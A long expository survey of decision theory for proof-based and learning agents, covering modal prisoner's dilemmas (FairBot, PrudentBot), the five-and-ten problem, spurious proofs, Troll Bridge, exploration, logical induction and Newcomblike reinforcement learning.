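In the prisoner's dilemma between programs, each player can predict the other's choice by proving what it will be. In this setting, Barasz and colleagues found a program that handles the exotic problem well but makes an absurd choice in an ordinary one.

FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and it cooperates with a copy of itself. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. This may look generous if we think of CooperateBot as a person, which the paper warns against. Its example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. If only her own choice mattered, she would stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it is very unlikely to. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's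 dilemma with the virus, which plays the part of CooperateBot. If she followed FairBot's rule, she would cooperate with the virus by going out and infecting her friends, in return for it not making her sicker.

The mistake is hard to remove from programs that, like FairBot, decide only by what PA proves about how their opponents treat them. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot will find that proof and cooperate in return. FairBot and CooperateBot then both provably cooperate with the program, which has no other information to tell them apart, so it must cooperate with both or with neither.

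The paper's solution, PrudentBot, also checks how its opponent plays against another program. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot and other copies of PrudentBot pass both tests. CooperateBot fails the second, so PrudentBot defects against it. The second test uses PA+1, which adds to PA the assumption that PA is consistent, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and PA can't show that no such proof exists without that assumption.

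PrudentBot is still not the best program against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. Suppose each player can keep $1,000 or have $3,000 paid to the other. CooperateBot and TrollBot both give, and each receives $3,000. PrudentBot and TrollBot both keep their money and have $1,000 each. TrollBot is the prisoner's dilemma equivalent of a rule that rewards bad judgement. Any program in this family that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach cooperation with some versions of FairBot that search for proofs in sufficiently strong systems.

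Barasz and colleagues nevertheless call PrudentBot "good enough" for the opponents one might expect to meet. Some of these ignore predictions altogether, as the virus does, and others cooperate with those who will cooperate in return, but nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. They regard their theorems as evidence that a theory can handle exotic cases without failing on common-sense ones, but not that such a theory is practical. Their judgement about which opponents arise naturally seems right, but they don't prove it, and they leave open whether it can be formalized.

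## Choosing ten dollars over five: agents that reason by proof

FairBot's mistake with the virus involved another player, but an agent that reasons by proof can also choose badly alone. In the five-and-ten problem, nobody predicts the agent's choice. It can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, knows this, and wants as much money as possible.

Most programs would treat the act as a variable, calculate the payoff for each value, and pick the act with the larger payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, accepts that an agent could evaluate its options correctly in much this way, by imagining other programs in its place. But an agent built for Newcomb's problem reasons, as modal UDT does, about what follows if its own program returns a certain act, and this reasoning can go wrong.

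### A valid proof that the ten is worth nothing

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a program that chooses between $5 and $10. It first spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

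This looks harmless because the ten is worth more. But let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof that favours the five, and takes the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, since a conditional with a false antecedent is always true.
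4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can verify this from the code, which means that it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it. Giving the agent more time to search doesn't help, because that makes it more likely to find the proof.

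*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a program hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement isn't trying to maximise anything, so its failure may not be interesting. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the ten the default. An agent that looked for any proof about what the two acts yield, starting with the shortest, would take the ten here, because each bill's value is very easy to prove.

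However, it is natural to give an agent a default act. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that realistic agents usually can't find the best act, let alone prove that it is best. A designer might instead build what she calls a meliorizer, which keeps to a fallback act unless it can prove that another act is better. A meliorizer whose fallback is taking the ten can fail in the same way as the program above.

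A satisficer, which takes any act that it can prove is good enough, does not have this problem. Suppose its threshold is $7. If it found a proof that taking the five yields at least $7, it would take the five and get $5, so PA would have proved something false. The satisficer relies only on a conditional about the act it takes. An agent that compares acts also relies on conditionals about acts it doesn't take, and those can be true merely because it doesn't take them.

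### A searcher that supplies the wrong proof

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev separated the agent from the program that finds its proofs. The agent checks the proof it receives. If the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent takes that act. Otherwise, it works on the problem itself. In the example problem, act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10.

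A malicious searcher can make this agent take act 1. The searcher goes through all possible proofs, looking for one of the sentence "if the agent takes act 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other act it gets at most 5". If it finds one, it gives the proof to the agent, which checks it and takes act 1. The first half of the sentence is then true because act 1 pays 5, and the second half is true because the agent takes no other act. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. Slepnev concluded that guaranteeing valid arguments isn't enough, because valid arguments can lead an agent to any act.

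A searcher can also do this by accident. Suppose the payoff program runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A straightforward proof that taking the 10 is better has to follow that calculation to its end, but the spurious proof can skip it because it never uses what taking the 10 really pays. A searcher that begins with the acts likely to have shorter proofs may then find the spurious proof first. So looking for short proofs first, a remedy that works with two banknotes, becomes less reliable as an act's consequences become harder to work out.

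Slepnev adds that if the long calculation returned 0 instead of 10, the same kind of spurious proof could lead the agent to the correct action. Anyone testing the agent on that problem would see it succeed and would not discover the flaw.

### Playing chicken

The standard repair came before Slepnev's example. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on his own and Nesov's ideas, adds a step before the agent compares any payoffs. The agent checks, for each act, whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If PA proves this of any act, the agent takes that act immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

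In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the payoff program that taking the ten yields $10. Suppose it also proved that taking the ten yields $0. PA would then prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, but the agent's first step would make it take the ten, so PA would have proved something false. PA proves only truths, so there is no such proof, and the same argument rules out a false value for the five. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the ten, without ever triggering its first step.

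Benson-Tilsen investigated whether a gentler approach would work. For each act, the paper's agents check the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Suppose the first payoffs an agent checks are $5 for taking the five and $0 for taking the ten. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would record those payoffs and so wouldn't take the ten. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent ends up with $5.

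If the agent had started with $10 for both acts, a proof that it doesn't take the ten would have made it record $10 for the ten and take it, so no such proof could exist. Benson-Tilsen shows that for agents of this kind, which know only the available acts and the possible payoffs, the only search order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest payoff for every act. This amounts to playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take an act makes that act look as good as possible. Modal UDT also searches from the best outcome down and gets much the same protection without a separate first step.

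The repair has drawbacks. It works by keeping the agent from knowing what it will do, and Benson-Tilsen isn't sure that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. It also doesn't extend well to agents that reason with probabilities. Their obvious counterpart to the rule is to take any act with probability zero, which in one framework may raise the act's probability only to an infinitesimal.

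Demski and Garrabrant doubt that real agents can do without the repair just because they are never completely certain what they will do. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong when it reasons on the assumption that it does. They also imagine an agent that nearly always takes the path on the left. It reasons that it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged machine would probably do other foolish things too. It therefore expects the right-hand path to end badly, whatever is actually there.

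### A problem that turns the repair against the agent

Fallenstein later found a version of the five-and-ten problem that modal UDT fails because it plays chicken. There are two acts and three outcomes. Writing a₁ and a₂ for "the agent takes act 1" and "the agent takes act 2", the outcomes occur under these conditions:

- Best: a₁, and PA does not prove ¬a₁.
- Middle: a₂.
- Worst: a₁, and PA proves ¬a₁.

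Every program that takes act 1, such as one that always does, gets the best outcome, because PA can't prove the falsehood that the program doesn't take act 1. So no program gets the worst outcome, but modal UDT still takes act 2.

It does so because PA proves the sentence "if modal UDT takes act 1, it gets the worst outcome", which we can call W.

1. Suppose PA proves W, and suppose modal UDT takes act 1.
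2. PA proves that act 2 yields the middle outcome, so the search ends there if it hasn't ended earlier. Modal UDT can therefore have taken act 1 only because it found a proof that act 1 yields the best or the middle outcome.
3. That proof conflicts with W, so together they prove that modal UDT doesn't take act 1.
4. Under the rules of the problem, act 1 then yields the worst outcome.
5. So if W is provable, W is true. PA can verify this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves W.

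With W proved, modal UDT can't take act 1. To do so, it would need a proof that act 1 yields the best or the middle outcome, and PA would then prove that modal UDT doesn't take act 1 even though it does. Modal UDT therefore takes act 2 and gets the middle outcome.

PA can't rule out its own inconsistency. In the only cases it can't rule out where modal UDT takes act 1, PA "proves" that the agent doesn't take act 1, and the agent, playing chicken, takes it in response. The agent is therefore judging act 1 by what would happen if its own logic had failed.

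Fallenstein's proof covers only modal UDT with plain PA. Making an agent with stronger axioms fail would require an analogous problem about what those axioms prove. The guarantee for fair problems doesn't apply to the original problem, which is not provably extensional. Any two programs that take the same act get the same outcome, but PA can't prove this.

In Fallenstein's problem, a designer also can't tell from the agent's proofs that anything is wrong, because the agent can prove exactly one outcome for each act and so appears fully informed. By contrast, if a problem rewards act 1 when PA is consistent and act 2 otherwise, modal UDT with plain PA proves nothing about either act and falls back on its default, so a designer can see that it lacks information.

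### Troll Bridge

Demski describes a related problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge with a troll under it or wade through the stream. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the pure-logic version, this means that the agent crosses and PA, the system it reasons with, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, crossing when the bridge explodes is worth −10, and wading is worth 0.

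Eisenstat's original, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and slightly different payoffs. Its agent takes the risky act if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes the safe one. Demski's proof for the bridge uses Löb's theorem, but a commenter suggested a shorter route. With Eisenstat's agent at the bridge, it goes like this:

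1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then it has found a proof that crossing yields 10.
2. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent's code responds to it by crossing. So PA proves that the agent crosses, and therefore that it gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

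PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. PA can't also prove that crossing yields 10. If it did, the agent would cross, but the two proofs together would imply that it doesn't. So the agent wades through the stream. A program that always crosses gets 10, because PA is consistent and the troll never blows up the bridge.

Playing chicken doesn't prevent this. PA never proves that the agent will wade, because if it did, it would follow trivially that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross. The argument derives its conclusion from the agent's reasons for crossing, without first proving that the agent won't cross.

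Demski thinks it is crazy for the agent to be certain that the bridge would explode. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, much as the EDT agent in the smoking lesion seems to treat abstaining as a way to avoid having the lesion. Demski doesn't object to the wading itself, since an agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so has no proof that the bridge is safe.

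According to Eisenstat, the mistake is reasoning from the act back to the proof search that caused it. That inference is valid, and an onlooker who saw this agent start to cross would be right to expect an explosion. But the agent needs to know what crossing would lead to. In a causal diagram, one can work this out by cutting the links between the act and its causes and following only its effects. Eisenstat argues that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent.

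He devised the example to refute Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths. The conjecture was roughly that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would have happened if A had been true. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a revised version, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

### Which cases are too contrived

The five-and-ten problem is ordinary in both senses. The payoff depends on which bill the agent takes, and there is no uncertain state for the act to be correlated with. Slepnev's example also has ordinary payoffs, and its only strange feature is the program that supplies the agent's proofs. So we can't excuse these failures by calling the problems contrived, though some of the agents are.

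Fallenstein's later problem isn't ordinary even in the wide sense, because its rules refer to what PA proves about the agent. Troll Bridge is harder to classify. Its rules refer only to the agent's act and a fact about arithmetic, but that fact is whether the agent's own system of reasoning is consistent. It clearly isn't ordinary in the narrow sense, because by this agent's reasoning, crossing would be conclusive evidence that PA is inconsistent.

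Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* defend the agent. One argues that an agent that can't be sure of its own logic does nothing wrong by refusing to rely on it. Demski also reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory think it makes perfect sense for the agent to regard PA's consistency as under its control, which would make the problem unfair. He agrees that the dispute depends on whether the agent can reasonably regard it that way.

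Another commenter called Troll Bridge a rare case and asked for a game of chess in which such reasoning would do harm. Demski conceded that he didn't think such cases were common. He uses outlandish examples because it is hard to work out what a theory implies in a complicated real situation.

He did give the example of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by exposing her queen. She reasons that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the attack, so she decides against it. After some argument, he accepted that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks foolish, for instance if one's skill varies from day to day. He still thought it was crazy to call a move foolish only because one would play badly after it, while expecting to play badly only because the move was foolish.

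The pure-logic version seems to be weak evidence of a practical problem. Its rules mention the agent's act only outside the box, so it is provably extensional and Fallenstein's guarantee applies. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, modal UDT can prove that crossing yields 10, and it crosses. A new troll could respond to the consistency of the stronger system instead, but this repeats the pattern of the evil problems, where stronger axioms solve one problem and another can be built to defeat those axioms.

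Demski has a stronger case in a version with probabilities, where the agent ought to be able to accept a small risk. The agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would leave it only a millionth of a unit worse off, because it is certain the explosion would happen.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that almost any theory will fail at the bridge if it judges an act by adding "I do this" to what the agent knows and drawing the consequences. It proposes letting the agent's expectation about an act differ from what the agent can prove about it, as long as the expectation matches what happens whenever the agent takes that act. An agent that expected 10 from crossing would then cross even supposing PA proves crossing is bad. Its crossing would no longer show that PA is inconsistent, so the argument against crossing would fail. The proposal was not yet a full theory.

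*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two weaker logics in which Löb's theorem doesn't cause this problem. This could remove the Löbian step from the five-and-ten argument. But an agent that knows it won't take the ten would still need a way to judge what the ten is worth, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true whether or not Löb's theorem holds.

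Everyday choices involve such judgements too, since comparing two options means considering at least one that the agent won't take. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people do this easily, though nobody has fully explained how. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might even think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd prediction does no harm, because it is about the bill she should leave anyway.

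## Agents that learn from experience

An agent that can take each bill and see what it gets can learn that the ten is worth more than the five without proving it. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies agents that choose repeatedly and adjust to the rewards. It offers the last of the four kinds of guarantee, a limit on how much the agent loses while it learns.

### Learning that ten beats five

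Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It estimates each bill's value from the average payoff so far and always takes the bill with the higher estimate. If it starts out believing that the ten is worth nothing, it takes the five forever and never discovers the mistake.

Exploration fixes this. On 2% of days the agent picks a bill at random, so it takes the ten on 1% of days and waits about 100 days on average for its first one. Its estimate then rises to $10. After that, it takes the five only on the 1% of days when it picks the five at random, which costs an average of 5 cents a day.

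The agent can do better by exploring less as it gains experience. Suppose it tries the $5 bill and the $10 bill once each, then explores on day t with probability 1/t. It never stops exploring, but over a million days it explores only about 13 times on average, and it takes the $5 bill on about half of those days. Its total expected loss is about $37 out of the $10 million it would have earned by always taking the $10 bill.

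That loss is the agent's regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. A regret bound is a theorem that limits the regret on every problem in some class. The limit usually grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the limit is 10√T, for example, the agent loses at most 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 10,000 units over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round.

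For this kind of learning to work, the payoffs on exploratory days must be a good guide to the payoffs on other days, and the agent must survive its experiments. Both conditions hold for a walker learning whether to carry an umbrella. Rain is no more likely on mornings when she experiments, and one soaking does no lasting harm. She needs more than one trial because the weather varies, but good and bad luck average out over repeated trials.

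### Acts that are too dangerous to try

An agent that never stops exploring will eventually try everything. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) gives examples of acts that would be catastrophic to try, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. The post predicts that an agent able to edit its own code would remove its exploration step.

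Even without an exploration step, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose learner will always end up choosing well. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak standard of eventual optimality and proves that no agent can meet the strong one. An agent can meet the weak one in some cases, but no computer could run the agent it describes.

An agent could instead explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. *Musings on Exploration* favours this, but concedes that the agent's behaviour then depends on its starting beliefs. If it begins almost certain that any departure from some routine leads to hell, it will follow the routine forever and never learn otherwise. The post suggests that the agent let a human choose whenever it suspects a trap.

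One commenter replied that what counts as a trap depends on how we describe our uncertainty. Suppose act A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while act B has a 50% chance of each. If the outcomes are truly random, the agent should take A and has nothing more to learn. But if hidden facts already determine where each act leads, A is a trap in some possible worlds, and the agent can't find out which world it is in without taking the risk. The commenter concluded that nobody can design an agent that handles every trap, but designers can aim for one that chooses well according to their own beliefs.

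### A troll that punishes experiments

The other condition fails in a version of Troll Bridge for learners. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as part of an exploration step, whereas the pure-logic troll responded to an inconsistency in arithmetic. The agent gets 0.5 for staying on the near side, 1 for crossing safely, and 0 for crossing when the bridge explodes.

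Suppose the agent meets a new bridge every day, explores on 2% of days by choosing at random, and initially expects 0.3 from crossing. Staying is worth 0.5, so it crosses only on the 1% of days when it explores and picks the bridge, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. Its estimate of the value of crossing falls towards 0, and it averages 0.495 a day. A program that always crosses gets 1 a day, because it never explores and so the troll never blows up the bridge.

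An agent that initially expects 0.8 usually does much better. It crosses deliberately on 98% of days and gets 1 each time. The explosions on exploratory days reduce its average payoff from crossing only slightly, to about 0.99, so it keeps crossing. Two agents with the same learning rule can therefore settle on different acts and continue to differ as they gain more experience.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that a similar troll can defeat almost any learner. If a learner adds a bonus to an act's score for the information it would provide, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. The post at first exempted Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this method still randomises, and the author agreed that a troll could target crossings that were not the agent's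 top-ranked act. The author thought that even a person might fail if the troll reacted to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual".

The post concludes that the problem is unfair because it undermines the controlled experiments that agents use to learn what causes what. That seems a reasonable excuse for a learner's failure, but it also shows how much the learner's guarantee depends on the world not reacting to its experiments.

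### A market in mathematical statements

Agents can learn about mathematics too, including what their own code will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language such as that of PA and refines these probabilities over time. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are efficient programs, and the algorithm sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing some easily recognised kind of true statement at 60 cents, a trader could buy those shares and profit without limit.

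An agent can use these prices to estimate the payoff of each act, conditional on taking it, and then take the act with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how such an agent can still fail the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and less if it takes the ten. Each bet is void unless the agent takes that bill. The other traders can't afford to correct the prices, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bet about the five is accurate and its bet about the ten is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

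This is the market equivalent of a spurious proof, and it illustrates Garrabrant's first obstacle, that an agent can't observe the results of acts it doesn't take. Exploration helps here as well. If the agent sometimes takes the ten, the trader's false bet costs it money, and the agent comes to take the ten on nearly every round. (One reply to the post points out that proof would also work in this example, if the market gave probability 1 to statements already proved. Learning is more useful where the agent can't prove what its acts lead to.)

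In a simple ordinary problem, the agent is guaranteed to learn which act is best if the payoff depends only on the act, in the same way in every round and for every agent, and no two acts have the same payoff. Exploration keeps the probability of every act above zero, so the market's payoff estimates eventually become accurate enough to rank the acts correctly. From then on, the agent takes the best act whenever it isn't exploring.

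### Newcomb's problem and a blackmail letter

Decision theorists have built an evidential rule and a causal rule on logical induction. The evidential rule scores acts as EDT does. The causal rule scores an act by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it while exploring, as in a randomised trial. The evidential rule can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where one would expect it to take only one. The causal rule can pay a blackmailer whose letter can't affect anything, though one would expect it to refuse.

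In the relevant version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the same market as the agent. If the market gives probability p to the agent's taking one box, the agent receives 10p − 1 for taking one box and 10p for taking both. The agent can look up p, so it learns that taking both always gives it 1 more, and it takes both except when exploring. As the market adjusts, p falls almost to zero, and the agent gets almost nothing. An agent that always took one box would get 9 a round.

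As with Eells's agent, the act provides no new evidence about the prediction. Exploration doesn't help, because the predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change the prediction. If the predictor instead knows exactly what the agent will do, taking one box yields 9 and taking both yields 0, and agents using either rule learn to take one box.

In XOR Blackmail, the agent suffers a disaster in 1% of rounds and loses 2 units. A researcher can predict both the disaster and whether the agent will pay if it receives a letter asking for 1 unit. The researcher sends the letter if exactly one of two statements is true, that there is a disaster or that the agent will pay on receiving the letter. This condition is called an "exclusive or", or XOR, which gives the problem its name.

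An agent that always refuses to pay receives letters only when there is a disaster, and loses an average of 0.02 a round. An agent that always pays receives them in the 99% of rounds without a disaster, and loses an average of 1.01 a round, 0.99 in payments and 0.02 from disasters. CDT refuses when applied to a diagram of the physical causes, because paying can't affect the disaster.

An agent using the learned causal rule pays, because it compares the rounds in which it received a letter and then explored. In those rounds, it lost 1 when it paid, with no disaster, and 2 when it refused, with a disaster, so paying seems to save 1. But the comparison isn't fair, because the researcher foresaw even the exploratory choices and used them to decide when to write.

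Agents that follow the causal rule and agents that follow the evidential rule appear to behave alike in both problems. They take one box and pay the blackmailer when the predictor knows exactly what they will do, and they take both boxes and refuse to pay when it knows no more than they do. So their choices depend more on how much the predictor knows than on which rule they follow.

The result also depends on how the agent explores. Suppose it explores by doing something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. If disasters are much rarer than explorations, an agent that often paid would regard a letter as strong evidence that it was about to pay. It would then be too sure of paying and would refuse, so it saves its money only because it keeps expecting to pay. With two transparent boxes, the same method loses the agent money. The agent sees the large box full only if it is going to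 take that box alone, so when it sees this, it becomes too sure that it will take one box and takes both. The predictor foresees this, and after a while the large box is always empty.

In Garrabrant's second obstacle, the agent learns a secret bit before choosing between the five and the ten. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor doesn't know it. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the five if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, which averages (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. The learner takes the ten both times and averages $10, because it gains nothing from the prediction when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can't change what it would have done on 0.

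Garrabrant compares this to poker and to people who act as though they might have a secret even when they don't, as Alice does when she hides a low card. A UDT agent would find the best policy, but nobody knew how to build one from a logical inductor, because its prices keep changing and don't contain a fixed set of starting beliefs to return to.

### Choosing among possible worlds

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent that uses logical induction without exploring. It has a finite list of hypotheses about its situation, each of which takes an agent's program and returns a payoff. It ignores any hypothesis that gives the wrong payoff for the agent itself, then acts on the remaining one that offers the highest payoff to an agent optimising for it. If the payoff is disappointing, the agent is more likely to ignore that hypothesis in the next round.

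This helps in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is weaker than the agent. The true hypothesis returns about $1,000,000 for the program "always take one box" and about $1,000 for "always take both". If the agent learns to use that hypothesis, it takes one box. The agent still doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

The original paper on the theory claimed that such an agent would do as well as any strategy on its list, provided that small changes in behaviour made only small differences to the payoff and that both behaviour and payoffs settled down in the long run. According to the write-up, these conditions exclude even predicting a sequence of bits, and the proof contains an error. Suppose the agent chooses between two moves and gets 1 for matching an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always playing one move earns 1, whichever move it is, so the two tie. The agent then mixes them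 equally and matches its opponent only half the time. One of the theory's inventors agreed that the proof was wrong.

The write-up also considers an evil problem with two boxes, one of them so attractive that the box itself is worth $10. Omega puts $1,000 in whichever box the agent won't take. After each round, the agent calculates that it would have done better with the other box. It ends up taking the attractive box about 50.5% of the time, when either fixed choice would have earned an average of $505. It actually gets about $5. (The write-up gives $502.50 for the fixed choices, which is a slip.)

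To exclude such cases, the write-up calls an environment "regret-free" if an agent optimising for it would not expect to do better by acting as if it were in a different one. The evil problem fails this test because an agent with a false belief about its situation would no longer match Omega's forecast. The problem passes if Omega instead models whichever agent is choosing, and in that version every agent gets either $10 or nothing.

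The write-up then conjectures that if every hypothesis on the list is regret-free, the agent eventually does as well as one that optimises directly for any hypothesis that keeps passing the check. Its author could neither prove nor refute this, but suspected it was false. If true, the conjecture would cover everyday problems that the agent meets repeatedly, as long as the list is finite and includes the right hypothesis. With an infinite list, the agent could keep pressing a button that gives electric shocks, because some hypothesis would always imply that the rewards begin with the next press.

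### What standard learners settle on

Most practical work uses simpler agents that estimate the value of each act in each situation and, over time, more often choose the act with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines how these agents behave when rewards depend both on their acts and on their policy, which is the probability of each act in each situation.

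Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Its designers could choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower journeys. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. But once many of these cars are on the road and people know they drive carefully, other drivers cut them off more often. Careful driving is then slower than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

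In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p finds 10 in the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5, so a learning agent moves towards taking both and ends up with 5. But the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, which rises to 10 if the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. This means that, given that the environment responds to this policy, no act is better than the ones the policy takes. The theorem requires that the learner's value estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only the acts it values most. If rewards don't depend on the policy, a ratifiable policy takes the best available acts, so the result agrees with what we want in ordinary problems. In Newcomb's problem, the only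 ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. (A learner that stops exploring early may settle on one box, because it never finds out what taking both would pay.)

In other predictor problems, the ratifiable policy is also the best one. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he expects the agent to be, and he can predict her policy but not the outcome of a random choice. In one version, escaping is worth 10, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, and meeting him in Damascus is worth 0. If she goes to Aleppo with probability q, so does Death, which makes Damascus worth 10q and Aleppo worth 10 − 5q. Her policy is ratifiable when these values are equal, at q = 2/3. This is also her best policy, worth about 6.7. In simulations, some learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

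But learners don't always settle on a policy. The paper proves that some cannot, and conjectures the same for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent, a win is worth 1, and a loss is worth −10. In experiments on this game, the agents kept switching their preferred move, and the cycles grew longer. A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards change continuously with the policy, but the agent may not reach one.

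A predictor of the agent's act poses less difficulty. Bell and colleagues note that if she forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, a learner faces an ordinary problem, because the chance of a reward depends only on the act. This may explain why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learners reached the solution that maximises expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box.

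### Guarantees about the act the agent takes

In some predictor problems, an agent has high regret whichever option it takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take a guaranteed 50 cents or a gamble. The gamble pays $1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, takes the 50 cents, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that gambles gets nothing when it could have had 50 cents, and one that takes the 50 cents could supposedly have had $1. Unless the agent can randomise in a way that the gamble's payoff does not depend on, its regret is 50 cents in every round, so no useful regret bound is possible.

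Low regret can also mean low earnings. If we calculate regret in Newcomb's problem by holding the contents of the boxes fixed, someone who always takes both boxes has no regret but earns less than someone who always takes one, who has a regret of $1,000 a round.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rationality without reference to the rewards that the other acts would have brought. Their agent considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended act and a predicted reward for it. The agent also estimates its own reward, and in the long run its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. If a hypothesis's predictions keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended acts. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

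One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount in its account, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but small allowances let them bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. The paper proves that, except in trivial cases, an agent with no more time than its hypotheses can't meet the standard.

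The main guarantee applies when, in every round, an efficient program can identify an act and calculate an amount that the agent is sure to receive for taking it. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of those amounts. In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the ten and get $10" is always accurate, so the agent averages $10 in the long run. In the umbrella problem, taking the umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather, so the walker averages at least 8. If the chance of rain were only 10%, leaving the umbrella at home would be worth 9 on average but would guarantee nothing. A further theorem covers that case, provided the weather is random enough that the agent can't predict it any better.

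In the 50-cent problem, the agent comes to take the certain 50 cents almost every time. The guarantee also covers Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is always right, since the agent receives $1,000,000 whenever it takes one box, regardless of what both boxes would have paid. But if the predictor uses the agent's own market, the payoff from taking one box depends on p, so taking one box guarantees nothing and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will do it.

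These cases differ in whether the amount is guaranteed every time the agent takes the act, whatever its reason. The troll that punishes experiments violates this condition, because crossing guarantees nothing to an agent whose tests the troll can recognise. Staying guarantees 0.5, so the agent still averages at least 0.5 in the long run.

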